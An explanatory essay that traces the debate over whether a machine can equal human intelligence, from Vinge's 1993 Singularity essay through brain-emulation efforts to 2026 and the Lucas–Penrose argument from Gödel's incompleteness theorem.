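# Can a machine equal human intelligence? The dispute since Vinge's 1993 essay

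## What Vinge said in 1993, and what human equivalence can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, and scientists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether one could match a human being. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who was also a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that most controversy in AI up to then was about "whether we can create human equivalence in a machine". Human equivalence here means intelligence that matches a human's. People who argue about it often have different claims in mind, and some of the best-known objections apply to only one of these claims.

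### A parenthesis in a NASA paper

Vinge gave the paper at Vision-21, a symposium on far-future technology held in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it, and most of the attendees listed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) worked for Lewis or its contractors. In the paper, which was not a survey of AI research, Vinge argued that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than ours. He called this event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

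Vinge listed four routes to that event. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the person counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. In the bracketed remark about controversy, which follows the first route, Vinge admitted that people dispute human equivalence but added that if it is achievable, more intelligent machines will soon follow. The other three routes start from human minds and do not need a machine that equals one. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route.

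In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly revised version of the essay, Vinge (1993) wrote only that there had been "much controversy" about human equivalence, and dropped the reference to AI as a field. The change from "most" to "much" replaced a claim about what a whole research field argued over with one that commits Vinge to very little. Vinge (2013), a reprint of *Technological Singularity* with notes from 2003, kept "much" without comment.

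When Vinge asked what might prevent the Singularity, he began with the "widely respected arguments" of Roger Penrose and John Searle against "the practicality of machine sapience". Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding does something no computer program can do. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never come if either argument is valid. He did not rebut either one in the paper, though he recommended a critique of Searle's essay in the bibliography.

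Vinge answered the two critics by citing a workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel supercomputers. By Vinge's account, the participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than living tissue and that algorithms (step-by-step procedures) are central to the existence of minds. They disagreed about how much computing power a brain has.

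This is thin evidence of expert opinion, partly because the points of agreement came from people who already wanted to build an intelligent machine. Vinge cited only a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, gave no number of participants, and remarked that their sympathies were easy to guess from the workshop's title. The host also had a stake in the answer. Danny Hillis had cofounded the company to build an artificial intelligence, according to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006). *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995) quotes a company brochure that promised "a truly intelligent machine".

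Ten years later Vinge decided that the 1993 text had missed the strongest objection. In the notes of 2003 Vinge wrote that people might get all the hardware they need and still fail to organize it, because large software projects defeat their builders. He offered a half-joking law for this case: the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of what the hardware can do. With *E* for the effectiveness of the software, *H* for that of the hardware and *k* for some constant,

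*E* = *k* log *H*.

If hardware doubles in power every two years, *E* then rises by a fixed amount every two years, so machines keep improving at a steady pace, without runaway growth.

### What AI researchers argued over about 1990

AI researchers at the time argued most loudly about method. The older camp, which practised symbolic AI, wrote programs out of explicit symbols and hand-written rules. It had built theorem provers, chess programs and expert systems, which give advice on one narrow subject and tend to fail outside it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who also spoke at Vision-21, complained in NASA's proceedings that a medical expert system might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. A second camp trained neural networks, which are made of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells and learn by adjusting the connections between them. These networks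 were good at recognizing patterns but poor at reasoning. Rodney Brooks at MIT led a third group, which built behaviour-based robots that had no central model of the world and reacted fairly directly to what they sensed. Brooks thought that intelligence had to grow out of perception and movement.

Moravec's view was close to Brooks's. He had no doubt that machines could reach human equivalence, but he thought symbolic AI had dealt with "about one millionth of the problem". He expected the fastest progress to come from robots that acquire the abilities of animals in roughly the order in which they evolved.

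The winter 1988 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar mix. Seymour Papert of MIT contributed "One AI or Many?", and Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and a persistent critic of AI, wrote "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" with his brother Stuart. Both titles concern the choice between approaches. David Waltz's "The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines", in the same issue, is closer to Vinge's question.

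Money was the other worry. Funding and prestige fell so far around 1990 that researchers speak of an AI winter. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the NASA panel that once someone had proved that neural networks could not do everything, "they weren't allowed to do anything". The supercomputer maker Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994, after its main customer, the Pentagon research agency DARPA, cut its purchases in 1991. Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Corporation* attributes the cut to complaints that DARPA was subsidizing the company at the expense of its rivals, so the cut is little evidence of lost confidence in machine intelligence.

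The dispute over possibility went on mostly elsewhere. Searle's 1980 paper came out in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints critics' replies next to the article, and Penrose addressed the general public. In January 1990 *Scientific American* ran Searle against the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who held that a machine organized more like a brain might well think. Philosophers also met over smaller machines. At a conference in Chicago in April 1991, Larry Hauser argued that a pocket calculator calculates, that calculating is thinking, and that it is surprisingly hard to avoid the conclusion that the calculator thinks. William Rapaport replied that mere calculating is not thinking. Both sides of the exchange are in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*

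Some evidence supports Vinge. Danny Faught, a student at the University of North Texas, spent months following and joining AI discussions on Usenet, an early system of internet forums. Faught's honours paper, *A Philosophical Survey of Artificial Intelligence* (1992), reported that much of the discussion among AI researchers was about whether computers can show particular human traits. This is a student's impression, and people on a public forum do not argue about the same things as people writing grant proposals. But the paper dates from the year before Vinge's essay, and Vinge may well have had the same kind of conversation in mind.

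Ben Goertzel, who later led a movement to revive the field's original ambition, remembers a different mood. In the 1990s, he told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), "people thought you were a nutcase" if you even talked about building real thinking machines. Goertzel was looking back thirty years, and his movement defined itself against the mainstream. But if he is even roughly right, many AI researchers of the time avoided the question of human equivalence rather than spending most of their energy fighting over it. "Much controversy" is therefore a safe description, but "most" is defensible only if "the area of AI" includes the philosophers, the popular authors and the forums.

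### Performance and mind, principle and practice

Vinge never defined human equivalence, but his examples show that he didn't require a machine to resemble a person. He wrote that some future "human equivalents" might do nothing but process signals, and would be more like whales than humans. He also allowed that an equivalent machine could be very slow. The phrase can still mean two different things.

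**Performance equivalence** means that a machine can do the intellectual tasks people do, about as well as they do. **Mental equivalence** means that a machine has understanding or consciousness as people do, rather than only behaving as if it did. Hauser's calculator illustrates the difference, since people at the Chicago meeting could accept its sums and still disagree about whether anything in it counts as thought. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had described the same reaction in "Why People Think Computers Can't" (*AI Magazine*, 1982). He wrote that most people accept that computers do things no person could do without thinking, but suspect that the thinking is an illusion.

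Observers can check a machine's performance by giving it a task and looking at the result. Moravec used this standard when someone in the Vision-21 audience asked how anyone would recognize a higher intelligence. He said it would beat us, "in business, for instance". There is no agreed test of that sort for understanding or consciousness. In 2026 people still confuse performance with these qualities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now the usual name for a machine of roughly human breadth and level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people who talk about AGI are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

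Vinge also failed to distinguish them, using "awake", "sapience" and "human equivalence" interchangeably, and this led him to concede more than he needed to. Searle denied that a program could give a machine a mind, but not that it could make a machine behave as if it had one. Even if Searle is right, a machine that understands nothing but does engineering as well as human engineers could still help design its successor, which is all that the process Vinge predicted requires. Penrose's view is a more direct threat to Vinge's prediction, because he thought human mathematicians can do things that no computer ever could.

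The other distinction concerns the word "can". Something is **possible in principle** if neither logic nor physics rules it out, and **possible in practice** if people can achieve it with the methods and resources available to them. In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but in practice there are far too many. More money, time and chips can remove only practical obstacles. Vinge described Penrose and Searle as arguing against the "practicality" of machine sapience, but both were arguing about principle. The practical worries in his essay are the unknown computing power of the brain and, from 2003, unmanageable software.

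The answer also depends on what counts as a machine. Penrose and Searle argued against digital computers running programs, not against every artificial device. Penrose thought that brains use some physical process that such computers cannot reproduce. *Excerpts from The Spike* reports Vinge's reply that if the process is physical, with nothing mystical about it, engineers can learn to use it too, even if the research takes some extra decades. If so, some other kind of machine could equal human intelligence even if Penrose is right about computers. Most of the dispute since 1993 has still been about computers, so it matters what a computer can do in principle.

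### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that does arithmetic and logic in the simplest steps he could find. A **Turing machine** has a tape, as long as it needs, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or a blank. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is in one of a finite number of states, and for each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what it writes on the square, whether it moves left or right, which state it enters next, and whether it stops.

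A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only a few rules. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and stays in the same state. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

Turing then noticed that a table of rules can itself be written on a tape as a string of symbols. He designed a machine, now called a universal Turing machine, that reads a description of any other machine *M* together with an input *x* and produces whatever *M* would have produced from *x*. This property, called **universality**, is why one laptop can run a spreadsheet, a chess program and a neural network without being rewired. A real computer has limited memory, so it is universal only for problems that fit in that memory.

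The **Church–Turing thesis**, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything that a patient clerk could work out with pencil and paper by following a step-by-step procedure, without any insight. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but few logicians doubt it. The main evidence for it is that Church, Turing and others defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions cover exactly the same functions.

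The thesis sets no limit on how long a computation takes, so it concerns what can be computed in principle and hardly at all what is practical. Turing himself proved that some well-defined questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, have no procedure that always answers them. The thesis also does not imply that a brain works by step-by-step procedures. An argument from Turing machines to human equivalence therefore needs a further premise about brains, and Penrose rejected that premise. Searle could accept it and still object, because he held that carrying out the right procedure does not amount to understanding.

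The table sorts five participants by what they believed around 1990. Moravec is at the confident end. In NASA's proceedings, he expected robots to reason like humans within half a century and people to eventually move their minds into machines.

| | Performance equivalence | Mental equivalence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | Denied for any digital computer | Denied for any digital computer | In principle |
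| Searle | Not denied | Denied that running a program is enough | In principle |
| Dreyfus | Denied for symbolic AI, since skill and common sense do not rest on explicit rules; doubted for neural networks | Not the main target | In principle against rules, in practice against neural networks |
| Moravec | Affirmed | Affirmed | In practice |
| Vinge | Affirmed as likely | Assumed ("awake") | In practice |

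## The argument that computation can reproduce what a brain does

The shortest argument from the Church–Turing thesis to human equivalence appeared in *Scientific American* three years before Vinge's essay. In *Could a machine think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) argued that if a person's responses to the world follow rules, some computer program would respond as the person does, and the remaining problem is to find it. They accepted this reasoning, although they expected symbolic AI to fail to find the program. But they only presumed that a step-by-step procedure could work out a person's responses, and the Church–Turing thesis does not establish this about brains.

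A longer argument tries to get it from physics:

1. A human brain is a physical system, and what a person says and does depends on what happens in it.
2. A computer can calculate the physics that matters to a brain's behaviour as accurately as needed.
3. An accurate enough simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs.
4. So a computer could, in principle, do any intellectual task that a person can do.

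The conclusion is performance equivalence in principle, even if the simulation takes a century over each reply.

### Brains, physics and approximation

Biology supports the premise that the brain is a physical system. Every organ of the body seems to be a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey laws, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sees no reason to exempt the brain. Anyone who denies this has to hold that a nonphysical mind changes what the neurons do, as Descartes believed. A person can believe that consciousness is something over and above physics and still accept the premise. Chalmers does, because he sees little evidence that consciousness affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

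The premise about computing the physics needs more explanation, since voltages in a brain vary continuously and a digital computer works in separate steps. Programmers deal with this by cutting time into short intervals. In one of the simplest models of a nerve cell, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage *V* across the cell's membrane drifts back towards a resting value *V*₀ while an incoming current *I* pushes it up. For each interval Δ*t* the computer calculates

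*V*(next) = *V* + (Δ*t*/τ)(*V*₀ − *V* + *RI*),

where *R* is the membrane's electrical resistance and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When *V* passes a threshold, the model cell fires, signals to the cells it connects to, and resets. Shorter intervals bring the result closer to the continuous equation. If the model omits something important, such as the cell's shape or its chemistry, the programmer can add equations for that too, down to single molecules if necessary.

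The argument works only if the physics is computable at every level that matters. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch made the best-known general statement that it is. He turned the Church–Turing thesis into the claim that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. He intended this to cover every object on which anyone could do an experiment, which includes brains.

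Turing's machine fails this test if the world obeys classical physics. A classical system has a continuum of possible states, more than finite inputs can describe, so a Turing machine can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it does satisfy the principle. For functions of whole numbers, that machine computes exactly what a Turing machine computes. An ordinary computer can also work out a quantum computer's behaviour by multiplying matrices, although this may take extremely long. Quantum effects in the brain, if they matter to thought, would therefore make a simulation slower but not impossible, and the argument about brains requires only an approximate simulation.

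Deutsch presented his principle as an empirical one, like the laws of thermodynamics. Logic does not rule out a device that decides, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever stop, though no well-tested physical theory allows one. That is good evidence for the principle, but a future discovery could overturn it, and Penrose expects such a discovery about the brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object for a different reason, because they deny that anyone can write adequate equations for a system as complex as a brain.

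### Why noise and chaos need not matter

A chaotic system magnifies small differences, which seems to threaten the premise that a simulation gives the same outputs as the brain. If errors in a simulated brain grow tenfold every second, a simulation that starts out correct to ten decimal places will diverge from the original after about ten seconds. Matching the original for each further second would require another decimal place of accuracy at the start. Nobody could measure a living brain that precisely. Heat also jostles the brain's molecules at random, so even a simulation with a perfect starting point would soon diverge.

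But if someone could rewind a person by an hour and run the hour again with slightly different thermal noise, the person might also choose other words or have another idea, and would be just as intelligent. "The same outputs" therefore has to mean outputs that this person, or some possible person, might well have given. In the same way, a weather model can produce a realistic spring even though it cannot predict which days will be rainy next spring. Deutsch used a similar standard for machines with random outputs, treating two as equivalent if each possible result is as likely from one as from the other. Chalmers set a weaker standard, requiring an emulation to reproduce only "approximate patterns of behavior".

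A programmer can imitate the brain's noise with a random number generator. Chaos would still make it impossible to predict one particular person's decisions a year ahead. It could also mean that a simulation needs more computing power, if thinking turned out to depend on molecular detail that a simpler model leaves out. Neither problem shows that a computer cannot match human performance.

### Functionalism and the replaced neurons

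The argument needs a further premise to get from equal performance to equivalent mental states. **Functionalism** is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, whatever material plays that role. The version that matters most for computers is computational functionalism, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes as the view that computational organization determines consciousness. This organization can include more than inputs and outputs, since two programs may sort the same list by different methods. A detailed brain simulation favours the functionalist's argument because it copies the brain's intermediate steps as well as its results.

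Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would by itself have a mind. A simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers replied that a simulated computer really is a computer, so a simulation keeps the properties that depend only on how a system's parts affect one another. He used a thought experiment to argue that consciousness is one of these properties.

Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a patient's brain with a device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so the patient behaves as before. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until no biological neurons remain. The patient still talks normally and still claims to be conscious. If the patient is no longer conscious, consciousness must have disappeared during the replacements, either suddenly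 or gradually.

A sudden loss would mean that one neuron, or some tiny part of one, made the difference between a full mental life and none, which Chalmers found extremely unlikely. After a gradual loss, patients would have much-reduced experience, perhaps seeing in black and white, yet sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers also found this hard to take seriously, because these patients would be rational and attentive but completely wrong about their own experience. He concluded that consciousness most probably remains throughout.

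A defender of the biological view can reply that the patient's testimony is not evidence of consciousness. The devices copy every cause of speech, so the patient would report full consciousness whether or not any remained. The argument then rests on the judgment that nobody could be so badly wrong about their own mind, and Chalmers conceded that the opposite is logically possible. Some theories also give a specific reason to expect a loss of consciousness. One of the fourteen objections that Campero and colleagues classify comes from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware. On this theory, a network of artificial neurons wired like a brain might be conscious while a conventional computer running the same model is not. Another objection is that processes inside cells, between cells and across the whole brain are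 too intertwined for any neuron to have a neat set of inputs and outputs that a device could copy.

The thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that carbon has some special power that silicon lacks, but much less reason to believe that every program with the right structure is conscious on every kind of computer.

### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

"In principle" is a weak claim, and in the same article Chalmers argued for a stronger one. His emulation argument runs as follows:

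1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

In Chalmers's argument, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. He makes exceptions for disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in building it. Chalmers made the argument robust by assuming little. He answered Searle by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He gave Penrose much the same reply as Vinge had, that engineers could use any exotic physics found in brains. The claim about future ability is the easiest to challenge, because it depends on progress in neuroscience as well as on what physics allows.

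His evolution argument does not require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. Moravec had made the same case in 1976 by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

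Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Any creatures who wondered about this would still live on a planet where it had evolved, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. Because of this **observation selection effect**, people cannot infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily.

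The strength of this objection depends partly on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved, so that finding favours neither the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily nor the hypothesis that it doesn't. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, easy evolution would then become 10^1000 times as probable as hard evolution, and the objection would fail. But that assumption would also outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, which many people will see as a reason to distrust it.

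Without the self-indication assumption, the argument has to rely on the details of evolutionary history. An observation selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence in our own line of descent, but not that we find anything similar elsewhere. Yet octopuses have good memories and use tools, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So the evolution of fairly sophisticated nervous systems from simple ones was probably not a freak event, although octopus intelligence may be of a kind that does not scale up to ours.

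Timing gives a second kind of evidence. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed at all, the fraction that succeed by time *t* out of a habitable period *T* is therefore

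(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into a period of perhaps 5.6 billion. If evolving intelligence takes seven very unlikely steps, about a fifth of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. If it takes a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would. Evolution may therefore have needed several such steps, but probably not hundreds. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence arriving so late in a planet's life suggests that most such planets never produce it.

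Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on the assumption about probability. That seems fair. The selection effect weakens the inference that intelligence is easy to build, but not the inference that it is possible, since one example proves possibility however lucky it was. Some of the luck may also not matter to engineers, who don't have to reinvent the living cell to build a computer.

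Researchers would be unwise to try to produce human intelligence by rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Shortcuts might reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, but the two found no good way to tell which.

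### How far brain emulation has got

Neuroscientists have meanwhile been working towards brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary omits. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event only if the writer did, and would otherwise lack the memory too.

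Emulating a brain requires a wiring diagram (a connectome), recordings of its neurons' activity, and a model that fits both. The table shows progress on these for the five animals in their report, with later results added.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple sensing in a virtual body |
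| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; checking in progress | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Whole cortex at rest |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

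Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. The diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly they affect one another, and many of the worm's signals travel by chemicals that bypass these connections. When one group stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and researchers still don't know which biological details an emulation needs. This shortage of data is enough to explain the slow progress, without uncomputable physics. But until someone completes an emulation, the argument's premises remain unconfirmed for even the smallest nervous system.

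In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which walked towards food, stopped to groom off virtual dust, and ate. The company acknowledged in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that its engineers had used walking controllers already trained to imitate real flies, and had chosen by hand how a few of the brain's output neurons would steer them. The model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones.

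A deliberately absurd experiment shows why such demonstrations are hard to interpret. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used the worm's 302-neuron network to control a virtual fly. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues thought random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's. Realistic behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model works as a brain does. The result is rather encouraging for performance equivalence, however, because the fly walked without a faithful copy of a fly's brain.

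In larger animals, simulations now cover more of the brain than anatomists have mapped. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, that models individual neurons with detail below the level of the cell. But anatomists have traced the wiring of only a small part of a mouse cortex, so a model of the whole has to infer most of the connections. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

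### Cost, date and method

The argument from physics sets no limit on the cost of reproducing a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. These figures do not include recording the brain's activity or running a model of it.

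The argument includes no date either, and Chalmers's "before long" can mean centuries. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported estimates of three to eight years for emulating a whole fly or zebrafish brain, and a few decades for a human one. The human estimate depends on researchers learning to infer what neurons do from their structure, because they have no prospect of recording the activity of all 86 billion.

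If its premises are true, the argument shows that at least one program with human performance is possible, a simulation of a human brain, but it doesn't show engineers how to build one. There may be many other such programs that are smaller, cheaper and structured nothing like a brain. Max Schons, who led the emulation report, told the Allen Institute that large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) are in a sense already brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture.

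## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's main reason for denying that a computer can simulate a brain comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and Penrose from 1989, that people can recognize these truths and can therefore do something no computer can. If they are right, no amount of engineering will enable a digital computer to match human performance. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

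### Formal systems and the Gödel sentence

A **formal system** consists of a precise language, a list of starting statements (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, so a computer can check a proof without knowing what it means. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Every machine that generates theorems corresponds to a formal system, and vice versa, so any limit on what formal systems can prove also applies to these machines.

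A system is **consistent** if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Consistency matters because in standard logic a contradiction implies every other statement. A system is **sound** if it proves only truths.

Take a formal system *F* that includes PA. Gödel's construction goes roughly like this:

1. Give every formula and every proof in *F* a code number. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers.
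2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the relation Proof(*x*, *y*), which holds when *y* is the code of a proof in *F* of the formula with code *x*. "Formula *x* has no proof" becomes "for every *y*, not Proof(*x*, *y*)".
3. Define a function diag(*x*). It takes the formula with code *x*, which contains a blank, puts the number *x* into the blank, and gives the code of the result.
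4. Let *U* be the formula "the formula with code diag(…) has no proof in *F*", where the dots mark the blank. Let *u* be the code of *U*.
5. Put *u* into the blank in *U*. The result is the **Gödel sentence** *G*(*F*). It means that the formula with code diag(*u*) has no proof, and diag(*u*) is the code of *G*(*F*) itself.

So *G*(*F*) is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. Suppose *F* did prove it. The proof would have a code number, and *F* could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of *G*(*F*). *F* would then also prove the negation of *G*(*F*), and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*(*F*), and *G*(*F*) is true. This is the main part of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Feferman (1995) points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that the arguments about minds use only this part. The other part, that *F* cannot disprove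 *G*(*F*) either, needs an assumption slightly stronger than consistency.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the same reasoning inside *F*. Let Con(*F*) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in *F*. Then *F* can prove

Con(*F*) → *G*(*F*).

If *F* could also prove Con(*F*), it could prove *G*(*F*), which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, at least in the form Con(*F*).

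### How Lucas and Penrose apply it to minds

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. Any machine that might be a model of the mind corresponds to a formal system *F* that is consistent and can do arithmetic.
2. The machine cannot produce *G*(*F*) as a truth.
3. A human mind can see that *G*(*F*) is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Adding *G*(*F*) to the machine's axioms produces a larger system with a Gödel sentence of its own. A programmer could automate this step to add an infinite series of such sentences, but a finite rule must generate the series, so the resulting system is also incomplete. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he then names a truth it cannot produce.

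Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins this game against one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that a person doesn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who says that a mind is a machine must mean some particular machine. He admitted that the truth that the machine can't prove might be trivial and that machines might outdo people in nearly every other way. Turing's theorem about programs that never stop is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines directly. But Lucas, in a later retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, said he preferred Gödel's because it also shows that the unprovable sentence is true.

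In *The Emperor's New Mind*, the book Vinge cited, Penrose applied the argument to mathematicians as a community:

1. Suppose that mathematicians all use the same algorithm, perhaps unknowingly, to judge mathematical truth.
2. If they knew this algorithm, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, although the algorithm could not establish it.
3. The algorithm cannot be too obscure for them to know, because mathematicians accept a proof only if they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious.
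4. So they do not judge mathematical truth by an algorithm.

The argument's weak point is its claim about obscurity. In the 1990 commentary *An undefended flank*, Butterfield replied that a mathematician can require each step of a proof to be obvious even if the brain processes that make it seem obvious are too complicated for anyone to follow.

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a stronger version, which does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to nine critics. Let "I am *F*" mean that *F* captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. A mathematician can then reason:

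1. Suppose I am *F*. My methods of proof are sound, so *F* is sound.
2. Add the statement "I am *F*" to *F*, and call the larger system *F*′. On my supposition the added statement is true, so *F*′ is sound as well.
3. So *G*(*F*′) is true, and *F*′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived *G*(*F*′) from the supposition that I am *F*, which is exactly what *F*′ should be able to do.
5. So I am not *F*, and the same goes for any other formal system.

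Unlike Searle, Penrose holds that no computer can properly simulate the physical action behind awareness, so he denies that a computer can equal humans in performance as well as in mind. He wrote in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would, at least in most cases, eventually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a conversation with a fluent, arrogant robot mathematician, but Penrose said he did not believe any computer-controlled robot could talk like that.

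### Who knows that F is consistent?

Gödel's theorem establishes only that *G*(*F*) is true if *F* is consistent. A machine can prove this conditional too, since PA is strong enough to do so. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that a person has to know that *F* is consistent to assert *G*(*F*) outright. Most mathematicians would say they know that PA is consistent, but they have no comparable grounds for saying so about a system that captures everything a human mathematician can do.

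Such a system might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement, works on it for a long time and answers yes or no. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) notes that logicians can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. Nobody could tell by looking at them whether they ever lead to a contradiction. Neuroscientists might one day discover which program a brain runs, but they would be using evidence from outside the system. *F* could use the same evidence to establish its own consistency without violating Gödel's theorem, which limits only what *F* can prove unaided.

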